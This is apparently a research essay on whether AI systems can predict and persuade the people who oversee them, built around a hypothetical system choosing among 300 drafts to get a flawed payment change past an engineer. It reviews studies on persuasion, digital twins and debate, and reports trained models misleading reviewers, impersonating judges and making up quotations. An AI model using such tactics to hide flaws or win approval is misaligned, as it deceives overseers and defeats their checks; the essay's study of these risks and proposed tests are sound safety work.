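*Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4, a model from 2023, could predict the results of 70 survey experiments with nearly 120,000 American participants. In such an experiment, researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare the groups' answers. The team had GPT-4 answer as members of each group would, then compared the effects it predicted with the 469 real ones. An early draft, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and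 real effects, where 1 would mean they lined up perfectly. In the published version, GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and its correlations stayed high for experiments that were not yet public when its training data ended.

Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. That error wouldn't stop a system from choosing the better of two messages. If it predicts that one wording will raise approval by 8 percentage points and another by 4, and the true figures are 4 and 2, it still picks the better one.

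Newer models can also forecast the results of economic trials. For *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans of trials whose results came out after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Using the average effect from the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082. On an exam whose marks have a standard deviation of 15 points, those errors would be about 0.8 and 1.2 points.

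The models also gave wider ranges for the effects that turned out to be harder to predict. A system that writes 300 drafts and sends one could use such ranges to hold back drafts whose predicted effects are uncertain.

All of these are forecasts of averages, so they don't show that a system could predict how the engineer in particular would react.

### Centaur

The best-known attempt to predict individual choices is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 further on more than 10 million choices that 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments, all rewritten as text. In many of these experiments, a participant chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payouts. Centaur reads everything the participant has seen and done so far and gives a probability for each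 possible next choice.

The team trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored each prediction as −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made, so lower is better. The average scores correspond to these typical values of p (strictly, geometric means):

- Centaur: 0.44, or 64%
- earlier cognitive models, each built for a particular kind of task: 0.56, or 57%
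- Llama without the extra training: 0.58, or 56%

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also beat them on familiar tasks with a new cover story or an added option. On logic problems, which the team had left out of its training, it typically gave a probability of only 19% to the answer a person chose, against 15% for Llama.

*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test on someone like the engineer. It used data from nine earlier studies in which programmers answered questions about code, and Centaur predicted the answers better than Llama did in seven of them. In the one study where every question had a yes-or-no answer, Centaur's typical p was 63% and Llama's was 54%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Only 14 programmers took part in that study, and they answered questions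 about code rather than deciding whether to deploy it.

Predicting such choices may not require Centaur's special training. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models information about the structure of one of the tasks, and some predicted people's choices nearly as well as Centaur did.

### From the next choice to a new message

Past choices can make the next one easy to predict. Suppose someone plays 100 rounds on two slot machines, choosing the left one for the first 55 rounds and the right one for the last 45. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices. But if we used the rule to generate every choice after the first, it would produce left every time.

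Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested whether Centaur has this weakness by feeding its own choices back to it in place of a person's. In one task, two machines swapped their chances of paying out after 50 rounds. Centaur often responded only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end, although it had predicted a simulated learner's next choices well. In another task, people explored more when they had more rounds left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur on its own choices in that task and reported that it scored and explored much as people did, so the two teams disagree about how humanlike its behaviour is.

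In a conversation, the engineer's real replies keep correcting the system's predictions, as participants' real choices did for Centaur. The system gets no such correction while it chooses among 300 unsent drafts. Her record may show that she approves nine reports in ten, but the system still has to predict how she will react to sentences she has never read.

Small changes of wording can make Centaur's predictions much less accurate. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of 30 descriptions of good and bad behaviour to alter its meaning. In one, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". On a scale from −4 to +4, people's average rating of this act rose from −2.9 to +0.5, while GPT-4o-mini's barely moved from −3.9. Across all the items, the correlation between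 Centaur's ratings and people's fell from 0.99 to 0.61. A current model would probably distinguish shaming from shaving, so this result may reflect the age of the models. But an adversarial system needs to compare wordings, and a high score on familiar wordings doesn't show that a model can do so.

*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) points out another gap in the evidence. In some of the original experiments, people saw pictures or had to respond quickly, whereas Centaur read a written version. The Centaur team never gave people the written version, so they don't know whether people would have made the same choices with it. This is a stronger objection to treating Centaur as a model of the mind than to its usefulness against the engineer, who reads her reports as text anyway.

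### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that has a detailed record of one person and answers questions as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They used the transcripts to predict each person's answers to a survey. The first version of the study reported that the predictions matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later.

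The team has since redone the study with Claude Opus 5.5 and added people's answers to other survey questions. The model now gives the same answer as the person 72.8% of the time, and people repeat their own answers 79.5% of the time, so the relative accuracy is 92%. That figure is flattering, because always giving the most common answer would be right 59.3% of the time, for a relative accuracy of 75%. A fairer measure is how much of the distance between that simple guess and people's own consistency the model covers:

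(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 0.67

A second model, which the team trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, reached 75.2%, or 79% of the distance.

Digital twins do much worse on unfamiliar questions. Another set of twins, Twin-2K-500, draws on more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), these twins reached 71.7% accuracy in their first test, or about 88% of people's consistency with themselves. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article. The score in these studies is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, answering 6 for someone who said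 5 would score 0.83.

| What the prediction uses | Park and colleagues: survey answers matched | Peng and colleagues: score on new studies |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.629 |
| Nothing about the person | 59.3% (most common answer) | 0.734 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.746 |
| Detailed record | 72.8% | 0.748 |
| Person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | – |

In the new studies, giving the twins hundreds of a person's answers made their predictions barely more accurate than giving them only 14 facts, such as age, income and party. The extra answers did help the twins rank people, raising the correlation between twins' and people's answers from 0.15 to 0.20, which is still weak. Peng and colleagues explain how ranking can improve when accuracy does not. If two people answer 2 and 4, predicting 3 for both is off by one point each time, and so is predicting 3 and 5, but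 only the second pair of predictions puts the people in the right order. Switching to newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not raise the correlation above 0.23.

Much of the difference between the two studies is probably due to the kind of question they asked. Park and colleagues asked about subjects the interviews had covered, such as politics, religion and family. The interviews directly stated the answer to about one question in ten, and gave the model a basis for inferring about four in ten. A system that predicts the engineer's next review from two hundred of her earlier ones is in a similar position. But when it has to predict how she would respond to a request unlike any she has had before, it is more like Peng's twins.

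In games with real money, even Park's model predicted people's choices no better than guessing the average choice for everyone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for the average choice. People's own choices changed by 0.21 between sessions.

Both teams also found that the simulated people were too rational. For example, an irrelevant extra option can sway people, but it did not sway Peng's twins. An adversarial system needs to predict the engineer's mistakes, which these simulations tend to leave out. This is only limited reassurance, because a system trained with rewards for approval can find a judge's systematic errors without simulating anyone, as in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues.

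A model may have a small average error even if it has learned little about the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that predictions of people's answers to personality questionnaires often stayed close to the population average. Similarly, if an engineer approves 80% of reports, a system that always predicts approval will be right 80% of the time but won't show which of two drafts the engineer is more likely to approve.

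### The next reply

There is less evidence on predicting what someone will write next in a conversation. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a test that replays real conversations between people and chatbots. At each turn, a model sees the conversation so far and writes the person's next message, which the researchers compare with the real one. A model trained to imitate users came closer to the real messages in meaning, length and rate of typing errors than models that were only told to play a user. It was also better at predicting when the person would end the conversation. But a predicted message can resemble the engineer's in all these ways and still say yes where she would say no.

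Simulated users may also be too agreeable. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) examines a widely used test for AI agents, in which the simulated user has a goal and ends the conversation only when the agent has met it. Such a user can't decide that it no longer wants the product. A system that practised on users like this would learn little about when the engineer refuses.

### How well people predict themselves

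Psychologists have found that people can be very bad at explaining and forecasting their own behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. The engineer might similarly be unaware that long lists of tests sway her, and deny it if a colleague asked.

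Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, asked students whether they would buy a flower in a coming charity sale. The students expected 56% of their peers to buy one, but 83% said they would do so themselves. In the end, 43% did. At least 40 in 100 were therefore wrong about themselves. If "yes" counts as a forecast of 100% and "no" as 0%, the students' forecasts about themselves score at least 0.40 under the squared-error rule from the engineer's ten reports. Someone who gave every student a 56% chance would have done better, scoring 0.26. So a forecaster can predict people better than they predict themselves without knowing anything about them individually.

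But that forecast couldn't identify which students would buy a flower. In a 2006 follow-up, Epley and Dunning found that self-forecasts were more biased than forecasts about other people but better at distinguishing who would do more of something from who would do less.

People also judge some of their own traits more accurately than other traits. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), Vazire compared 165 people's ratings of themselves with ratings by friends and strangers, and checked them against behaviour in laboratory tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety, but their friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity, traits on which people are more tempted to flatter themselves. If people are similarly tempted to overrate their own carefulness, the engineer's colleagues may know better than she does how carefully she reviews.

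In a direct test, a model and a person would each forecast what the person will do, and researchers would compare both forecasts with what the person did. Neither Park's team nor Peng's ran one, and no well-known study seems to have done so. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell came close in 2015. Their model used people's Facebook likes to predict some life outcomes better than the people's own personality questionnaires could, but people filling in a personality questionnaire aren't forecasting what they will do.

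Park and colleagues' results suggest that people would predict their own opinions more accurately than either model. Someone asked to forecast their answer in two weeks' time would presumably give today's answer, which would be right about 79.5% of the time. People would probably also predict their own choices in the money games better, for the same reason. The model would have its best chance of predicting better than they do on behaviour like buying the flower, where people's good opinion of themselves distorts their forecasts. Approving a report too quickly may well be another example.

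### A test on real reviewers

The evidence is strong only for predicting how a typical person will respond, and it comes mostly from surveys and trials. AI systems can predict a particular person's opinions when those opinions are close to information the model already has about that person. They can also predict a person's next response when it is a repeated choice in a simple task, but researchers have not yet shown that they can do this for decisions in open conversation.

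A company could test all three on its own reviewers, using an isolated copy of its software so that no bad change goes live:

1. The system gets each reviewer's past reviews, and writes many flawed reports.
2. It picks the ones it expects a particular reviewer to approve, while software picks others at random. The reviewer sees both sorts, mixed in with ordinary work.
3. Before each batch, the system, the reviewer and a colleague each forecast how many flawed reports of each type the reviewer will approve.
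4. When the reviewer asks a question about a report, the system records a prediction of the reviewer's next decision before it answers.
5. Some reports come back months later with the names changed, to measure how consistent the reviewer is.

Comparing the system's picks with the random ones would show how much its predictions help it get past a reviewer. If 1% of random flawed reports pass and 7% of the chosen ones do, as with the weakest predictor in the earlier example, reviewers would approve about 2 of 200 random reports and 14 of 200 chosen ones. Telling 2% from 1% would take several thousand reports. The company could then introduce a two-page cap and repeat the test to see how far the system's accuracy falls and how many reviews it needs before its accuracy recovers.

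## Does predicting people better make a system more persuasive?

A system that can predict what the engineer will do may still be unable to influence what they do. The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that models change people's minds mainly by giving them more information than a human persuader could, and that using facts about the listener makes them only slightly more persuasive. But most of those experiments were about political opinions, where extra information rarely hurts the persuader's case, while a system with a flaw to hide has to be more careful about what it reveals.

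### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

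The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The debaters researched the issues beforehand, practised on real participants, and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI models still outperformed the humans, moving ratings about 14 percentage points further than the control conversations did, 6.0 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did.

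The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. They were still 4.1 points behind. In the same experiment, the researchers limited some of the AI persuaders to roughly the length and speed of a debater's messages, and this removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters:

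| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

The fourth experiment tested whether the AI could also persuade people to donate money. Participants had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI increased it by 21.3p, more than three times as much.

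These effects mostly faded. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no longer detectably more generous after four and a half months.

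### More claims, whether or not they are true

The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders.

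Counting only the accurate claims gave a worse prediction (R² = 0.75). The people in the conversations were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

The restricted AI is the best evidence that the advantage came from how much the AI said in a given time rather than from a better understanding of the listener. Slowing the AI down didn't make it worse at understanding people, so if it had understood its listeners much better than the debaters did, it should still have beaten them with messages of the same length. It only matched the debaters who had been coached.

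Short messages may also leave less room to use what one knows about a listener, so this doesn't prove that such knowledge is useless. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a persuader who makes more claims may simply be more likely to hit on the one that convinces a particular person. If so, making many claims is a substitute for predicting which one will work. A system that could make that prediction would need to give the engineer only one claim instead of all 37.

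### Telling the system about its listener

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models are more persuasive when given information about the listener. The experiments involved 76,977 British adults and 19 models. In the simplest version, the model received the person's initial rating and their written reasons for it. Other versions trained the model on personal data, including age, party and ideology. On average, personalisation made the models 0.43 points more persuasive, and no version added more than 1 point. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence made it 2.3 points more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible.

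The models without personal data could still learn about people from their replies, so the comparison slightly understates the value of knowing one's listener.

*Can AI Change Your View?*, a University of Zurich study, tested personalisation outside a survey. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written comments on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. In the personalised condition, one model inferred the original poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments, and the models writing the replies used that profile. Personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time, compared with 17% for generic AI comments and 3% for comments by people.

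The experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain from personalisation. With roughly 160 posts per condition, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 9. It also had a serious consent problem. The university's ethics committee approved the study, but the people the accounts were meant to persuade had not agreed to take part, and the researchers planned to tell the forum only after the experiment ended. The secrecy also weakened the science, since the researchers couldn't ask posters whether the inferred profiles were correct.

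A message based on a wrong profile can be less persuasive than one based on no profile. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared appeals written for the reader's own age group, gender, politics and religiosity with generic appeals and with appeals written for a very different reader. All were at most 280 characters long, so a better profile couldn't lead to a longer message. People rated GPT-4.5's personalised and generic appeals as equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7 in the second of two studies) and its mismatched appeals as less persuasive (4.55).

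The effects on donations were small and inconsistent. Participants could divide a ten-cent bonus among six charities. In the first study, personalised appeals raised no more than generic ones. In the second, charities with personalised appeals received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for those with generic appeals, a difference of about a quarter of a cent.

*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites similarly mixed results from other research. Messages tailored to people's personality or values were more persuasive in some experiments, but in others, which were large, tailoring added little to a good generic prompt.

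### When saying everything backfires

Knowing the listener matters more in a task where the persuader has to withhold some facts. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals, A, B or C. Suppose the persuader wants A and the target starts out preferring C. Two facts that the target lacks would move it to A. But if it learned all the facts, it would choose B, so a persuader who reveals everything loses.

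In some games the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in others it had to find out by asking. The target was a program that followed fixed preferences, a person playing a role with assigned preferences, or a person acting on their own. OpenAI's o3 model and human persuaders won this often:

| Target | o3, target's mind hidden | o3, target's mind shown | People, hidden | People, shown |
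|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| Person with their own views | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 did worse than chance when the target's mind was hidden and won about two games in three when it was shown. It could use the target's preferences when told them, but hardly ever worked them out by asking. With people playing a role, the difference between the two conditions was too small to be statistically reliable. With people acting on their own views, the difference was very large, even though o3 revealed about the same number of facts in each condition (5.1 hidden, 4.9 shown), so the gain didn't come from revealing more facts.

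That last result rests on only 23 games of one kind and 18 of the other. Moore and colleagues dropped more than half of the games in that experiment because the targets' first choices didn't match their stated values. When they relaxed this rule, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The engineer's situation is more like this game than a political survey. A report that includes every test result will include the one that reveals the flaw. To hide the flaw, the system has to predict correctly which results she already has, which ones she will ask for, and which omissions she won't notice. Extra claims can't replace those predictions, and some of them would let her find the flaw.

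### Choosing replies by their predicted effect

A system can also use predictions without any personal facts, by writing several replies and sending the one it predicts will work best, as the system with 300 drafts did. For their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would move a person's opinion, given the conversation so far. At each turn, a model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and the predictor picked one.

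Choosing among candidate replies this way made Meta's open Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive. A small Llama model rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

The predictor partly favoured replies with more information. With its help, the Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. Across the persuasion strategies in the same experiments, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so 1.15 claims would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.3-point gain. That relationship may not hold for this comparison, but if it roughly does, most of the gain came from picking better replies rather than from adding claims. This gain is the strongest evidence in these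 experiments that predicting a listener's response makes a system more persuasive.

Some simple mathematics shows what limits the gain. If the true effects of the candidate replies follow a bell curve, then on average

gain = ρ × s × m

Here s is the standard deviation of the replies' effects on this listener, and ρ is the correlation between predicted and true effects. m depends only on the number of candidates, and is about 1.6 for 12 candidates and 2.9 for 300. If s is 5 points and ρ is 0.2, choosing among 12 replies gains about 1.6 points.

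Doubling the accuracy, ρ, doubles the gain, but choosing from 300 replies instead of 12 increases it by only about 75%. If the replies are nearly identical, s is close to zero and even a perfect predictor gains almost nothing. The formula may also explain why profiles have added so little. A detailed record of each person raised the correlation for Peng's digital twins only from 0.15 to 0.20. If a profile improved the choice of replies by the same amount, the gain in this example would rise from 1.2 points to 1.6.

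The formula describes an average shift in opinion. A system looking for the rare draft that gets past a careful reviewer can gain much more from a mediocre predictor, as in the 300-draft example.

### Arguing for the wrong answer

The payment change is either safe or not, while political proposals have no right answer. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion on questions with a right answer. People took a ten-question quiz with two options per question and earned money for correct answers. Most had a chat partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. On each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

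People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. When a partner argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82% with Claude and 78% with a person. When the partner argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 55% with Claude and 62% with a person. Claude was therefore better than people at both helping and misleading, and its advantage was larger at misleading. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 was no more persuasive than people overall but, like Claude, was better at misleading.

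Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders wrote 14, so its advantage here too may come from writing more. Liu and colleagues found more support for another explanation, that Claude used more words that express total conviction, such as "completely". But Hackenburg and colleagues found in their 2026 data that their AI persuaders used such words less than people did. The teams disagree about the mechanism, but neither explanation requires the AI to have any information about its listener.

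Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank as the quiz went on. It started at about 13 points and fell by about 1 point with each question, mainly because of questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. People who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice less often afterwards, 60.5% of the time compared with 72.6%. There was no such drop for human persuaders in the same situation.

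The engineer may likewise trust the system less after catching it in a mistake. But she has to know enough to catch it, and the quiz takers who became more sceptical were already sure of the answer. A system with a good model of her could limit its doubtful claims to subjects she doesn't know well.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

Everyone in these conversations was there to discuss the persuader's topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied a persuader that has to wait for an opportunity to raise its topic. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they instructed the chatbot to argue covertly against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other users had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had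 one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by an estimated 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert chatbot had a small effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

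The covert chatbot had unusually good access to information about its users. It had talked with them for weeks, and the researchers had asked those who already used an AI to bring a document from that AI describing their preferences. The chatbot had few chances to use this information because basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the topic.

Lack of opportunity was only part of the explanation. Among users who did receive the covert arguments, the researchers estimated an effect about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. Users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one, which again fits the idea that persuasion depends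 on volume.

Having few chances to persuade people limits a system's influence on voters more than its influence on the engineer. Her job is to read what the system writes about the payment change, so every report is a chance to persuade her. The study is more relevant to a system that tries to change her general attitudes, for example by making her more sceptical of the security team over months of unrelated work. That seems hard to do without her noticing. Even though the chatbot was restrained, its users were slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

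### From a survey answer to an authorisation

None of these experiments involved a trained reviewer deciding whether to authorise something. The participants were mostly online volunteers with little at stake. Changing a survey answer had no consequences for them, and even the donations came out of a £1 bonus. The engineer is answerable for what she approves, and she can run tests, ask a colleague or wait until tomorrow.

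She also knows that the system may be wrong or may be trying to mislead her. Warnings and training seem to help people resist persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some people read a warning before an AI tried to change their views. For *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), researchers had people play the part of a language model in training before exposing them to AI persuasion about donations, payments and hotels. The exercise multiplied the odds of successful persuasion by 0.58, so an AI that would otherwise succeed half the time would succeed about 37% of the time. The quiz takers in Liu's experiment also had a warning of a sort, since they knew their partner might not be helpful, but Claude still misled many of them.

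The same shift on a rating scale can produce many extra approvals or none, depending on how close the engineer already was to approving. Suppose she approves a change when she is at least 80% confident that it is safe, and that 1 of 100 flawed reports makes her that confident without any persuasion. The system then raises her confidence by 14 points on every report. If 9 of the other reports had left her between 66% and 80% confident, she will approve 10 flawed reports instead of 1. If all the others had left her below 66%, she will still approve only 1. A system that can predict her confidence would focus its persuasion on the reports that leave her just short of 80%.

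Two of the more reassuring results apply poorly to oversight. Opinions drifted most of the way back within months, but an approval only needs to last until the change goes live. People are also likely to hold firmer views about politics than about a software library they have just heard of. They may resist a basic income for reasons they have held for years, whereas the engineer's only view of the payment change might come from the report.

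### The missing experiment

Researchers have varied how much an AI persuader can write, and they have varied whether it has a profile of its listener. No well-known experiment varies how accurately a system predicts its listener while holding throughput fixed, with a trained reviewer making the decision. The test on real reviewers proposed earlier would show whether a system's choices beat random ones, but not how much the result depends on its accuracy. An experiment that separates accuracy from volume could use the same isolated copy of the software and work like this:

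1. Reviewers agree to take part, knowing that some reports are flawed and that the system may try to mislead them.
2. Whenever a reviewer asks about a report, one model writes 12 possible answers. Each is 50 words long and makes three factual claims, and the chosen one arrives after the same delay.
3. In different conditions, the choice among the 12 is random, or a predictor makes it using data on reviewers in general, this reviewer's own record, or another reviewer's record that it treats as hers.
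4. The researchers score every predictor on the random condition, by comparing its forecasts of approval with what the reviewers decided.
5. They repeat everything with answers of 300 words and 18 claims, and count how many flawed reports the reviewers approve in each condition.

The fourth step is necessary because nobody can observe how a reviewer would have reacted to the 11 answers she didn't see. Random choice at least keeps the predictors' preferences from affecting which answers they are scored on.

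The experiment would have to be large to detect small effects. Distinguishing a 10% approval rate from 12% takes about 3,800 reviews of flawed reports per condition, or roughly 31,000 for all eight conditions. Distinguishing 10% from 20% takes only about 200 per condition, so a company could use a much smaller experiment to find out whether its reviewers face a large danger.

If approvals rise with prediction accuracy for both short and long answers, better prediction is dangerous in itself. If they don't rise for either, the company should worry more about how much the system writes than about how well it predicts its reviewers. Approvals might also rise only for short answers, because a system with room for 18 claims doesn't need to predict which three would be enough to win approval. Limiting length would then make the system less persuasive overall but make its model of the reviewer more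 useful.

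## Do debates stay accurate when the judge can be exploited?

In most of the persuasion experiments, one AI system tried to change a person's mind and nobody argued back. Debate adds an opponent with a reason to expose whatever the first system gets wrong or leaves out. Researchers have tested whether this keeps human and AI judges accurate. An older experiment with no opponent shows the problem most clearly.

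### Training on approval alone

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models to win approval, then measured how well people could judge the models' output. Some models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, and another wrote short programs. The reviewers were 35 freelancers and 10 engineering and computer science students. They had three minutes to judge an answer or ten for a program, earned more for correct verdicts, and could run the programs on their own test cases.

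Training the models raised reviewers' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. In one version of the reading task, reviewers accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. The trained models selected or made up evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

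The programming task used a very simple model of the overseer. Reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 easy tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the AI when its program passed the two easiest tests. The correlation between this reward and the reviewers' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different reviewers' verdicts (0.63). Training on this reward was enough to make wrong programs more convincing to real people.

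These models were tiny by current standards and the reviewers were rushed, so the percentages probably don't apply to the engineer and her payment software. But a more capable model should find such shortcuts more easily, and engineers are often rushed too. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that had recognised deliberately sabotaged models almost perfectly. It did no better than chance on their own models, which had become misleading without anyone intending it.

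### Adding a critic during training

Kenton and colleagues found that a model trained without a critic earned more and more reward from an AI judge while its accuracy fell. They also tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics and used a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as an unchanging judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

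One version had no critic. In another, the same model also played a critic, which saw each solution and argued against it before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of the votes that the solution lost. A third version used the true answers as the reward, to show how well the model could have done with a perfect judge. Peak accuracy on new problems was:

- judge alone: 72.6%
- judge with a critic: 74.7%
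- true answers: 77.3%

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on a fallible judge: (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6).

Two percentage points is a small gain. The critic's more important benefit is that accuracy levelled off after the peak instead of falling. This matters because a company that trains a system on work with no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so it doesn't know when to stop.

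The unopposed model used crude methods. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. It also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When the model faced a critic, it didn't develop a habit of impersonation, but it still took shortcuts.

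Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong enough training against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents this.

They also tested a weaker judge, which could not reason before answering and had to keep its verdict under fifty words. The unopposed model fooled this judge sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. With both, accuracy nearly matched the stronger judge's accuracy with a critic alone. A judge who can't work out the answer has more to gain from hearing both sides. This is encouraging for the engineer if she knows less about the code than the systems do.

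The rewards also overrode the models' instructions. Kenton and colleagues told some solvers to give wrong answers, but the solvers learned during training to solve the problems anyway, because correct solutions were easier to defend. Critics told to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws ended up attacking nearly everything, just like critics without that instruction.

### The critic learns to fool the judge too

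The critic needed a word limit. In early trials without one, its criticisms grew longer and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. If the critic wins whatever the solver writes, good and bad solutions earn the same reward, so the solver can't learn from it which are better.

Limiting the critics to 50, 100 or 150 words prevented the collapse, but they still used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. They also made up quotations when facing the weaker judge. The limit may also exclude honest criticism, since a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain.

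Kenton and colleagues can tolerate a dishonest critic because they discard it after training and keep only the solver's first answer. Excessive criticism also tends to make judges reject good work rather than approve bad work. For the engineer, a false alarm about the payment change means a delay, which is less serious than a false approval that could cost customers their money. But if the critic objects to every report, she may stop reading its objections and lose the protection it was supposed to provide.

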